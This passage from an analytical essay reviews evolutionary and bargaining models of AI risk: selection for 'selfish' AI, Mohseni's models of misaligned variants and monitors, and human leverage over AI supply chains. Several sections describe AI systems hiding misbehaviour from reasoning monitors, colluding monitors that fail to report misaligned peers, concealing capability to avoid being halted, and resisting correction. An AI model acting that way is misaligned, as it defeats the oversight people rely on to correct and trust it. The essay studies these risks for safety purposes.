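Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions. Lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals because this makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts any trait that expands AI's influence at human expense as selfish, so a system that puts people out of work behaves selfishly even if it has no concept of a person. This broad definition makes the second step easier to accept but less alarming, because an accounting program could be selfish in this sense and still do exactly what its owner asks.

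Selection can also favour more worrying traits. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only to avoid getting caught, so it will sometimes lose. A system that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a firm relies on it for daily work, will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Because people reward answers they believe are right, training can favour systems that only appear useful.

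Animals help each other mainly when they are related or can expect help in return. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms could fail between people and AI systems. The case is strongest for returning favours, since a system gains little by helping partners who can no longer do anything for it. He concludes that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because others would build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. He proposes worldwide coordination, which could weaken the competition, as well as institutions that reward cooperation and constraints on AI systems.

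### Breeding and wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is far from the standard Darwinian case on most of them.

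| | Evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly small, random mutations and recombination | Deliberate changes, some of them complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, since developers borrow each other's methods |
| Choice of which variants reproduce | Made by nobody | Made by developers and customers |

Lewontin's conditions cover both dog breeding and the evolution of wolves, but breeders have often produced meek, obedient animals by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions halfway through his argument. They say he shows that AI systems undergo selection in a sense that includes breeding, then predicts traits that only unguided selection tends to produce.

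Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI systems are fully domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich give the example of GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with slightly different copies of itself. The example is less reassuring now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still decide whether to release a new model.

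They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time.

Breeders can also do harm without meaning to, because the traits they select for may differ from the traits they want. People who liked flat-faced dogs ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe. The equivalent danger in AI is that developers select for good behaviour under observation. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which deliberately hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. That answers one version of the worry, but even a system with no plan to deceive can benefit when a test doesn't distinguish good conduct from the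 appearance of it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour while continuing it.

Markets could have a similar effect even if every company wants safe products. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy and argue that ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish technology. The aviation comparison works best where customers suffer the harm and can see who caused it. Airlines lose passengers when their planes crash, but a company may gain customers if its AI system quietly cheats people who aren't its customers.

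### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen made a different criticism in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments to put the probability of doom above 80%, although biology and economics have many mathematical models he could have adapted.

Cowen wanted any such model to include two things. First, people will, at least initially, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so it isn't obvious that they would choose ruthless software. Second, people can use the contracts economists design for workers whose effort an employer can't observe. A worker who doesn't mind risk will accept pay that depends entirely on results, which gives them an incentive to work as hard as the employer would like. A worker who dislikes risk needs some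 guaranteed pay, and so will shirk a little. Cowen added that if AI systems shirked completely, people might stop investing in them, which is itself a form of selection.

Both suggestions depend on people being able to judge results. A chatbot can please its users without serving them, as when it flatters them, and payment by results rewards whatever the employer measures. Still, Cowen was right that the outcome depends on how people choose. Hendrycks described this only in words, but Lo, Zhao and Mohseni put human responses into equations in two drafts from November 2026. All three used AI systems to help with the mathematics.

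### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour AI systems that help people even though helping uses up resources. They consider a lineage, meaning all the instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as a family of models. In each generation, an instance either uses all its resources to produce more instances or diverts a share c of them to helping people.

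Helping seems only to disadvantage an instance until a failure occurs. Each generation has a probability p of a failure, which hits the whole lineage at once because its instances share weights and infrastructure. The instances then need people to restore them, which happens with probability s for an instance that helped and 1 − s for one that didn't. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. At 50%, people restore both kinds equally often.

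Growth compounds over generations, so one disaster can undo many good years. Suppose people restore only helpful instances and the lineage can't restore itself. A lineage that never helps anyone will grow fastest for a while and vanish at the first failure. One that always helps is safe but grows slowly. A mixture does best in the long run, much as a household does better with some insurance than with none or with nothing but insurance. If restoration is the only thing people offer, the share of helpful actions that selection favours is

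f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

with negative results counting as zero and results above one as one. H is the number of instances that human restoration adds for each instance restored, and A is the number that each instance can produce after a failure without human help. The formula starts with the value of helping as insurance, then subtracts for human mistakes and for the lineage's ability to look after itself.

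Suppose failures hit 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. If people always target correctly and systems cannot restore themselves, selection favours systems that help 20% of the time. If people target correctly only 95% of the time, the favoured rate falls to about 15%.

Two thresholds mark the point at which it reaches zero. Selection favours some helping only if targeting accuracy satisfies

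s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

or, for a given accuracy, if self-restoration satisfies

A/H < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, people must target with at least 86% accuracy for helping to persist, even if the lineage can't restore itself. Even with perfect targeting, helping disappears once the lineage's own capacity reaches about a fifth of the human capacity. AI systems would therefore stop gaining from helpfulness long before they could do without people.

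Ordinary rewards can do much more than rescue after a disaster to make selection favour helping people. Let B be the extra resources, such as money or chips, that people give an instance they favour in normal times, as a fraction of what it would otherwise have. If (2s − 1) × B is at least c, selection favours helping all the time, however rare failures are. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This is close to Cowen's first suggestion. It makes the outlook less bleak than the insurance argument alone does, because people already pay for AI systems they find useful. But they would have to reward systems for benefiting people in general, not only for pleasing whoever pays.

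The insurance argument also requires instances to act independently, so that some help while others don't. If all instances of a lineage act the same way, the lineage can't hedge. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none, and complete helpfulness survives only if self-restoration stays below a stricter limit.

### How the conditions erode

A lineage can spend resources on restoring itself, for example through backup computers. Each unit of resources spent on helping people brings (2s − 1)H/c units of restoration after a failure. If a unit spent on backups brings more, selection abruptly switches from favoring lineages that help people to favoring those that build backups. With 95% accuracy (s = 0.95) and a 10% cost (c = 0.1), the switch happens when each unit spent on backups brings more than 9H units of restoration.

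Self-restoration can also become relatively more important without any new technology. If people can supply only a fixed amount of restoration, each instance gets less as the AI population grows, so A/H rises. This would apply to technicians and spare chips, but not to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

Targeting has a different weakness. Checking AI systems costs money, but everyone benefits from the result, so in Lo and Zhao's model people who don't check do better than people who do. Accurate targeting dies out unless those who check keep enough of the benefit. Even then it needs a critical mass, because a few careful people can't change how AI systems evolve. The model is too pessimistic about institutions because it treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads through births, whereas a government can pay inspectors out of taxes within a year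 or two. But companies and countries, like individuals, do have an incentive to let others pay for checking.

A little helpfulness may not be enough either. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more common relative to people. In one simulation, people needed AI systems to help at least 32% of the time. Helpfulness passed that level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI. AI systems with no ability to restore themselves could not drive humans to extinction, because their own numbers collapsed along with the human population. That result supports Samuel Butler's hope that machines would be kind to people they depended on, but only while the dependence is complete. The extinctions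 in other runs follow largely from the assumption that self-directed activity harms people, which Lo and Zhao don't base on any account of how AI would cause that harm.

In Lo and Zhao's model, people can also punish systems they judge to be self-directed by cutting their reproduction, with a 10% error rate. Helping takes 10% of resources, faking helpfulness takes 15%, and escaping human control takes 20%. With these values, genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty makes selfishness worth the risk. A larger one makes it safer to fake good behaviour, because honest systems are sometimes punished by mistake while successful fakes never are. Better tests widen the range of penalties at which genuine helpfulness wins.

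To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values for failure rates, costs and other parameters. Assuming no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in 2.4% of them. With a reward of 20% in normal times, the figure was 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. Still, they suggest that rewarding good behaviour all along is a better plan than relying on gratitude after disasters.

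### When misaligned variants spread

Mohseni's model of selection is simpler, and is part of a larger argument about bargaining. It has no disasters. Variants of an AI system grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to people and keeps the rest. A misaligned one leaves nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of what it has. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

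σ × q < x

If aligned variants leave people 10% of their resources, they keep 90%. Misaligned variants leave people nothing but lose 50% of their resources if detected. With a 40% chance of detection, they lose 20% on average and keep 80%, so they die out. If the chance of detection fell below 20%, they would keep more than the aligned variants and take over. The more aligned variants leave to people, the higher the chance of detection or the penalty must be to prevent this. If aligned variants left people half their resources, a 50% penalty would only make the two types equal, even if detection were certain.

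Detection becomes less reliable if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, since misaligned monitors don't report misaligned variants. Let z be the misaligned share of the population. The detection probability is then 0.4 × (1 − z), and the two kinds of variant do equally well when

z = 1 − x/(σ × 0.4) = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5

At that point, the probability of detection has dropped to 0.2 and the expected penalty to 0.1, which equals what misaligned variants gain by leaving people nothing. If 40% of the population is misaligned, the expected penalty is 0.12 and misaligned variants shrink as a share of the population. If 60% is misaligned, the penalty is 0.08 and they take over. A population can therefore look stable for years and then be taken over by misaligned variants after one bad batch of models. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they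 check, which is harder when companies already rely on AI reviewers.

Mohseni counts developers who retire a bad model and customers who abandon it as monitors who impose a penalty. His condition therefore covers the breeders on whom Boudry and Friederich rely, and it specifies how effective they have to be. He also shows that one well-aligned AI system among many would not be enough. If systems grow by keeping resources, those that give some to people grow more slowly than those that don't, and what people receive eventually falls until they are no better off than before AI.

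The model doesn't specify how fast this happens, but its equations allow an estimate. If aligned variants leave people a tenth of their resources and nobody detects the misalignment, misaligned variants that start as 1% of the population reach half of it after the population has doubled about 60 times. That takes about 18 years if the population grows tenfold each year, the rate at which Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow. If aligned variants leave people half of their resources, it takes a little over two years. Selection can also be slow in Lo and Zhao's model. In three simulations of what happens after human control ends, the AI population needed between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to the behaviour that selection favoured. When the advantage is small, developers who notice a harmful trend have time to retrain their models. Selection is more dangerous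 when the advantage is large or when nobody can see the trait that is spreading.

### What could be measured today

Mohseni's result depends on the assumption that variants which keep more resources spread faster. Models don't currently spread that way. AI systems own nothing, their earnings go to developers, and a model gets more chips if customers like it. A model that diverted money would gain no instances unless it could secretly use the money to rent computers. The assumption would begin to hold once AI systems controlled their own budgets or copied themselves without permission, which is also when Boudry and Friederich would call them feral.

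Lo and Zhao's insurance result depends most on failures that would destroy every instance except those someone restores. They say they know of no record that could be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Such a failure is hard to imagine for today's models, because their developers store copies of the weights in several places and would restore a profitable model whether or not it had benefited anyone else.

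Other quantities can be estimated. Developers can estimate how much alignment reduces performance or raises running costs by comparing a model with and without its safety training. They can estimate detection by planting models trained to misbehave among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitors catch, and can repeat the test with monitors that are copies of the planted models. The result would probably be too optimistic, since the planted models would misbehave only in ways somebody had thought of. Researchers could measure targeting by checking how many customers leave after a developer admits that a model has harmed outsiders. They could measure self-restoration by shutting agents down in a sealed network and seeing whether any get themselves running again.

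Hendrycks's second step can also be tested, using the selection term in the Price equation. Researchers would need to score many models for traits such as flattery, rule-breaking and resistance to shutdown, then check whether models with more of these traits gain users and successors faster. Developers hold most of the usage figures this would require.

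## Bargaining power when AI no longer needs people

People can reward good AI systems and penalise bad ones only if they control something those systems use. At present they control nearly everything AI systems use, because no system can run for long without human labour. Robots could replace that labour, which would leave people with much less to bargain with.

### What AI systems still need from people

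Every stage of chip making depends on a few companies and their staff. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC for manufacturing and packaging, a small group of Korean and American firms for fast memory, and Nvidia for leading chips and the software most developers use with them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a plant for the most advanced chips needs tens of billions of dollars and engineers whose expertise is hard to replicate. Without those engineers, too few of its chips will work for the plant to make money.

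Builders and electricians are scarce too. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports that 58% of American construction firms in a 2026 survey said data centres were increasing competition for workers, and that data centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work. AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) reports that the shortage limits how quickly companies can build.

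A finished data centre employs few people but can't run without them. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* describes how a manager spent Thanksgiving week of 2022 looking for a transformer to replace one that had failed a test, then arranged the swap without interrupting service. More than half of data centre operators now have trouble finding qualified staff, and experienced managers are the hardest to find.

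AI also depends on human savings, because somebody has to pay for the chips and buildings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how rapid automation can reduce its own funding, because lower wages leave workers with less to save. Suppose a wave of automation raises profits by $100 billion a year and needs an extra $50 billion of investment a year. If owners save 40% of the added profits, they supply $40 billion, and the other $10 billion has to come from elsewhere, such as workers' savings. Automation "breaks away" once the extra savings from profits cover the extra investment.

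AI systems have no legal standing, so a person or company has to own the data centre and sign the contracts. An Oklahoma lawmaker has proposed a bill to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood, and at least five other states have passed or considered similar bills, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). A bill in Ohio would also stop AI systems from owning land, intellectual property or bank accounts, according to Realnoe Vremya's *В Огайо предложили запретить признавать искусственный интеллект личностью*. In California, people who develop or use an AI system can no longer defend themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

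Nobody has counted the people AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She wants somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how the number shrinks. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes a start by using public data to trace links between organisations, but a link between two companies doesn't show how many workers either needs.

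### When AI could support itself

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that robots would have to maintain the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the buildings that house them. In January 2026 she thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

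They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly intelligence, which is improving fast. Lee thinks robots also need much better hands, and bodies that last. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. His example is sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't.

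They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is more convincing for chip plants, where the profits are large, than for the thousands of minor suppliers they depend on. Her argument for those suppliers relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any job.

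Her forecast would require robot production to grow very fast. Cotra says manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled output every year, after ten years they would be making about ten million a year and would have made some 20 million in all. That is roughly enough to replace tens of millions of workers if each robot did the work of one or two people and rarely broke down. Specialised machines would reduce the number needed, but today's humanoids can do little useful work, so manufacturers would have to start doubling output before the robots were good enough to replace workers.

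Growth could be much faster once robots can build robots. *The industrial explosion* estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Robin Hanson considers it plausible that the economy could double about every month. All three estimates assume that machines can replace nearly all workers, which Lee disputes.

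AI's dependence on people will probably fade gradually. In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three milestones for an industry. It reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce anything at all without people, "parity" when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. No major industry has reached even adequacy. A modern farm, for example, would produce nothing without people, even with good tractors. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within about five years, with the production of chips, power and robots following later.

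### Mohseni's model of the bargain

Mohseni asks what would happen to people as this dependence declined. His model treats humanity and the AI population as two parties dividing one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The other quantities are:

- s, the productivity of resources in human hands. It was 1 before AI, and AI raises it.
- κ (kappa), the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with all the resources and full human cooperation.
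- θ (theta), its independence, the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human labour, institutions or infrastructure.
- α (alpha), its alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare rather than its own goal.

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−s × x), so each extra bit of resources helps people less than the last. The AI achieves κ × (1 − x) of its goal if people get enough to keep working, and only θ times as much if they don't. Its overall payoff is

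(1 − α) × goal achieved + α × human welfare

Before AI, people's share of resources, s, was 1, so their baseline welfare was 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, a share of 0.1 gives people the same welfare as before.

If bargaining fails, people may lose a fraction δ (delta) of the baseline, through fighting or because the AI takes land, energy and materials they used to have. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop has made a deal that both sides prefer to a fire, but he is worse off than before the gang arrived. In bargaining theory, each side can count only on what it would get without a deal. How they share any gain above that depends on bargaining power, which includes patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments.

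Suppose an AI with a capability of 100 doesn't care about people at all (α = 0). If it leaves them a share of 0.1 and they cooperate, it achieves 90. If its independence is 0.6, it would achieve only 60 alone, so it does better by sharing. If its independence is 0.95, it would achieve 95 alone, and sharing would leave it worse off. The two options are equal at an independence of 0.9, provided that a share of 0.1 is enough to keep people working. A more capable AI has the same threshold, because capability multiplies both sides of the comparison. With a capability of 1,000, the AI would achieve 900 by sharing, and 600 or 950 alone.

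Below the threshold, a deal that leaves people at least as well off as before is possible but not certain. Suppose a share of 0.05 is enough to keep people working, and they would lose half their baseline welfare if talks failed. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them exactly 0.05, leaving their welfare at 0.39, about 62% of what it was before AI. This would happen even if the AI couldn't do anything without them. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, because no system would give people more than their cooperation was worth.

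People can also have leverage by threatening damage, for instance by cutting off power to data centres. Someone who could destroy 20 units of output would threaten a fifth of what an AI with a capability of 100 produces, but only a fiftieth if its capability were 1,000. When s is 10 and the AI is fully independent, people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output to get back to their baseline. Even if they can, the AI would do better if people didn't exist, so it has a reason to remove the threat.

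### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once independence reaches 1, and without such threats, only alignment can keep people at their baseline. An AI with a capability of 10 gives up 1 unit of its goal by leaving people a share of 0.1, and this produces 0.63 units of human welfare. The exchange is worth making only if α × 0.63 is at least (1 − α) × 1, which requires an alignment of about 0.61. In general, the minimum is

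κx / (κx + b)

where x is the share that restores the baseline and b is the baseline itself. More is necessary if the AI has all the bargaining power.

| Capability | Minimum alignment under any bargaining rule | Minimum if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The minimum alignment rises with capability because a more capable AI could do more with the same land or energy, so it gives up more by leaving them to people. Imperfect training raises the minimum further. If developers train an AI to care about a measure that responds only half as strongly to human welfare as it should, a nominal alignment of 0.95 has the effect of about 0.90, which would not be enough at a capability of 100.

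The individual numbers mean little, because they depend on the units chosen. If human welfare ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the minimum at a capability of 1,000 would be 0.61 rather than 0.99. Nobody could measure a real system's alignment on this scale. But for any fixed choice of units, the minimum approaches 1 as capability grows.

This limit also assumes that the AI always has a use for more resources, and that the value of that use keeps growing with capability compared with what people could do with the same resources. To test how much this assumption matters, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. When the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, the AI needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in about 42% of cases. When that value didn't grow, the AI never needed that much. In both versions, people ended up better off even with no alignment in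 37% of cases. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

### Deals made before independence

People will have the most leverage before AI becomes independent, so they might use that leverage to secure good terms for later. But an AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, since it could ignore them once people could no longer respond. People might therefore stop AI from becoming independent even when both sides would have gained from continuing.

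In one of Mohseni's examples, people make such a wasteful stop in 65% of the situations he considers if the AI doesn't care about them. The figure rises to 86% at an alignment of 0.8 and falls to zero only above about 0.995. Moderate alignment makes the problem worse because it gives people a better deal now, so they have more to lose later. A binding commitment would help both sides, but it would have to be enforceable against an AI that might later outthink the enforcers.

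To stop at the right time, people also have to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any highly capable system, such a system benefits from appearing weaker, provided that hiding its capability has little downside and usually works. This applies even to an aligned system that values continuing its work, so concealment wouldn't prove misalignment. Mohseni therefore recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

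### Whether people would be cheap to keep

Matthew Barnett expects AI to push wages below subsistence but is more optimistic about conflict. He argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. He reasoned that it takes few resources to satisfy people who want only food, housing and comfort, and that an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking these away.

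Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about consumption. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and correction interferes with its goal however modest the goal is. In a version of the model in which the AI has all the bargaining power and no amount of wealth makes up for losing all control, the minimum alignment is

ρg / (ρg + c)

where ρ (rho) is how likely people are to correct the AI if they have full control, g is how far it achieves its goal, between 0 and 1, and c is the weight people give to control. If g is 1 and c is 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.64 when ρ is 0.9. Better oversight requires a more aligned AI because the AI gives up more by accepting it. Still, this minimum doesn't approach 1 as capability grows, so Barnett's argument makes the problem much easier if its assumption about goals is right.

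AI systems' demand for resources may keep growing, since developers want systems that keep finding useful things to do, and companies' pursuit of profit has no obvious limit. But people give most AI systems tasks that end, such as repairing a database, and a system that has finished its task has no further use for resources such as farmland.

Shulman and Bostrom show how small a share of resources people might need. They consider what would be morally right if digital minds could get far more well-being out of resources than people can. They compare giving everything to people, giving everything to digital minds, and giving people 0.01% and digital minds the rest. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For ordinary people, it may be over 90% as good as having everything, because the economy would be so large.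 If output grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what the world produces today.

Growth of this kind lowers the alignment people need. If s rises from 10 to 1,000 along with capability, the minimum alignment in Mohseni's model stays at 0.61, because the share people need to get back to the baseline shrinks as fast as the AI's use for that share grows. But people need a certain amount of land, food and energy, and technology can reduce that amount only so far. If an independent AI doesn't care about people and they can't threaten it, it also has no reason to leave them even a 0.01% share.

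Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the hard part is making such a division last. A basic income shared equally with a rapidly growing population of digital minds would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. They suggest limiting how fast digital minds may multiply and requiring anyone who copies themselves to share their vote with the copies. They also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. That might work, but it relies on alignment, so it can't replace alignment.

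### An AI that leaves people alone

An independent AI might get everything it wants elsewhere. If it takes nothing from people, they lose nothing when bargaining fails, as Mohseni concedes. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how this could happen in space, where machines can tolerate conditions that kill living things. An AI-run industry could import complicated parts from Earth, make heavy ones from local materials and gradually import less. The AI would then escape human interference without conquering anyone.

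An AI could leave Earth alone and give up almost nothing, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this should not reassure us, because a superintelligence would not spare Earth even a little sunlight just because the Sun is big. Whether he is right depends on the AI's goals. An AI that always wants more would eventually take Earth's share too, but one with limited goals, or even slight concern for people, would not.

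The years before AI industry in space can run without parts from Earth may be more dangerous than the years after. While AIs still need those parts, they have reasons to cooperate with people, but they also compete with them for factories and energy.

### Law and property

Weak people keep their property in most countries because courts protect it, and some authors hope the law will protect people from AI in the same way. Hanson argued in 2009 that having everyone accept the same law matters more than having everyone share the same values. Under a shared law, people could live on income from their property, as pensioners do. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides gain from repeated trade.

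Such rights restrain an AI only while future trade is worth more to it than what it could take now. Suppose trade with people brings it 1 unit a year. At a discount rate of 5%, that trade is worth 20 units today, so seizing property worth 15 units would leave the AI worse off. If people become less useful and trade brings only 0.1 units a year, future trade is worth 2 units today, and seizing the property would leave the AI better off. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this limit by excluding from their proposal the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people.

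A better argument for the legal approach is that AI systems may need property law to deal with one another, and one that robs people weakens the law that protects its own property. That incentive would keep people safe even if they had nothing to offer. But a legal system can protect some owners and exclude others. Colonial courts upheld contracts between settlers while governments took land from the people who already lived there.

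Once people can no longer enforce the law, either another AI system must enforce it or the AI must be bound by constraints built into it. If another AI enforces the law, it matters whether that AI cares about people. Mohseni counts built-in constraints as a form of alignment. Law is therefore most useful for getting through the period when AI still depends on people.

The American bills against AI personhood take the opposite approach to Salib and Goldstein's by keeping AI systems dependent on human owners, which preserves some human leverage. But a system that can't own or earn anything also has no property or income to lose by breaking the law, and no legal way to pursue its goals. Which policy is safer may depend on how capable the systems are. For example, a ban on AI bank accounts wouldn't restrain a system that could persuade somebody to open an account for it.

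### Mitochondria and livestock

Some very unequal biological partners have stayed together for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, descend from free-living bacteria and have lived in their hosts for more than a billion years. Cattle and dogs have lived with people for thousands of years.

Mohseni replies that the weaker partner survives either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which leaves the host in control. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs, much as American farmers gave up working horses. In a similar relationship with AI, people would be in the position of livestock, which survive on terms their owners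 set.

The record is somewhat more encouraging than this reply suggests, because nearly all complex organisms have kept their mitochondria or some remnant of them, and *Monocercomonoides* is a rare exception. Dependence can therefore last a very long time when a partner is hard to replace. But evolution has no goal of replacing mitochondria, whereas companies are spending heavily to replace human labour.

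### Who would hold the leverage

So far, humanity has been a single party in the model, but AI depends on some people far more than on others. If several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Only a supplier that the AI can't replace, or a group of suppliers acting together, can hold out for more.

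Mohseni considers a case where 5% of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. Even with zero alignment, this elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off, alignment must be 0.81 when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Average human welfare can therefore look good while most people are worse off than before AI. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

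Those assumptions are plausible. Governments can restrict exports of chips and chip-making machines, and companies can decide which customers to supply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that the strength of such a chokepoint depends on how long others would need to build or approve a substitute and how large their stocks are. A company that controls one bottleneck still depends on others. South Korea's memory makers, for instance, import machinery and chemicals. No company or country can therefore use the supply chain's full leverage alone. Governments and companies could use it together, but the general public would still not control it.

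If AI systems remain obedient tools, the bargain is between the people who own them and everybody else, and alignment in the model then means how much the owners care about others. Oil-rich states are a worrying precedent, because governments that depend little on taxes from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world through automated industry. If a country with 5% of world industrial output doubled its output every year while the others grew by 3% a year, it would overtake all of them combined in under five years.

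Workers could lose bargaining power well before AI stops needing them. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which people work under AI direction, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Cotra and Lee imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do, and Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people entirely. An electrician can charge a lot today because few others have her skills. If the AI supplies the skill, almost anyone with working hands can take her place, and the AI could depend completely on human workers while paying each very little.

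Voters have another kind of leverage, because a data centre needs permission from the place where it is built. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* cites a CNBC report that voters backed several limits on data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. The governor-elect of Texas wants to pause new approvals until residents have more say. But states can undercut one another, just as workers can. Georgia had more data centre construction in June than any other state. It exempts data centres from sales tax, and AJC reports that many of its communities also offer property tax breaks. A company that one state turns away can build in another, unless the states agree on common terms or a national law sets them.

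## Whether a less capable party can stay in control

People often direct others who are stronger, better informed or more skilled than they are, without bargaining over every decision. For example, patients direct surgeons and shareholders direct executives. If similar arrangements worked with AI, people might stay in control of systems that outperform them.

### What control requires

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who warn about losing control seldom explain what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a lottery winner wasn't in control, because the win was luck, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do.

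By this definition, people could lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelmed the courts, people could no longer rely on them for justice, even though no AI would be running them. People could also stay in control of what matters to them without controlling every AI system, as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without steering each sheep. It is also possible to have control at one level and not at another. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time even though it doesn't control how its driver takes a corner.

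Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control:

- **Goals.** Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. A patient in a coma can't do this, and neither can a deadlocked parliament.
- **A working loop.** They must sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then sense again. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room.
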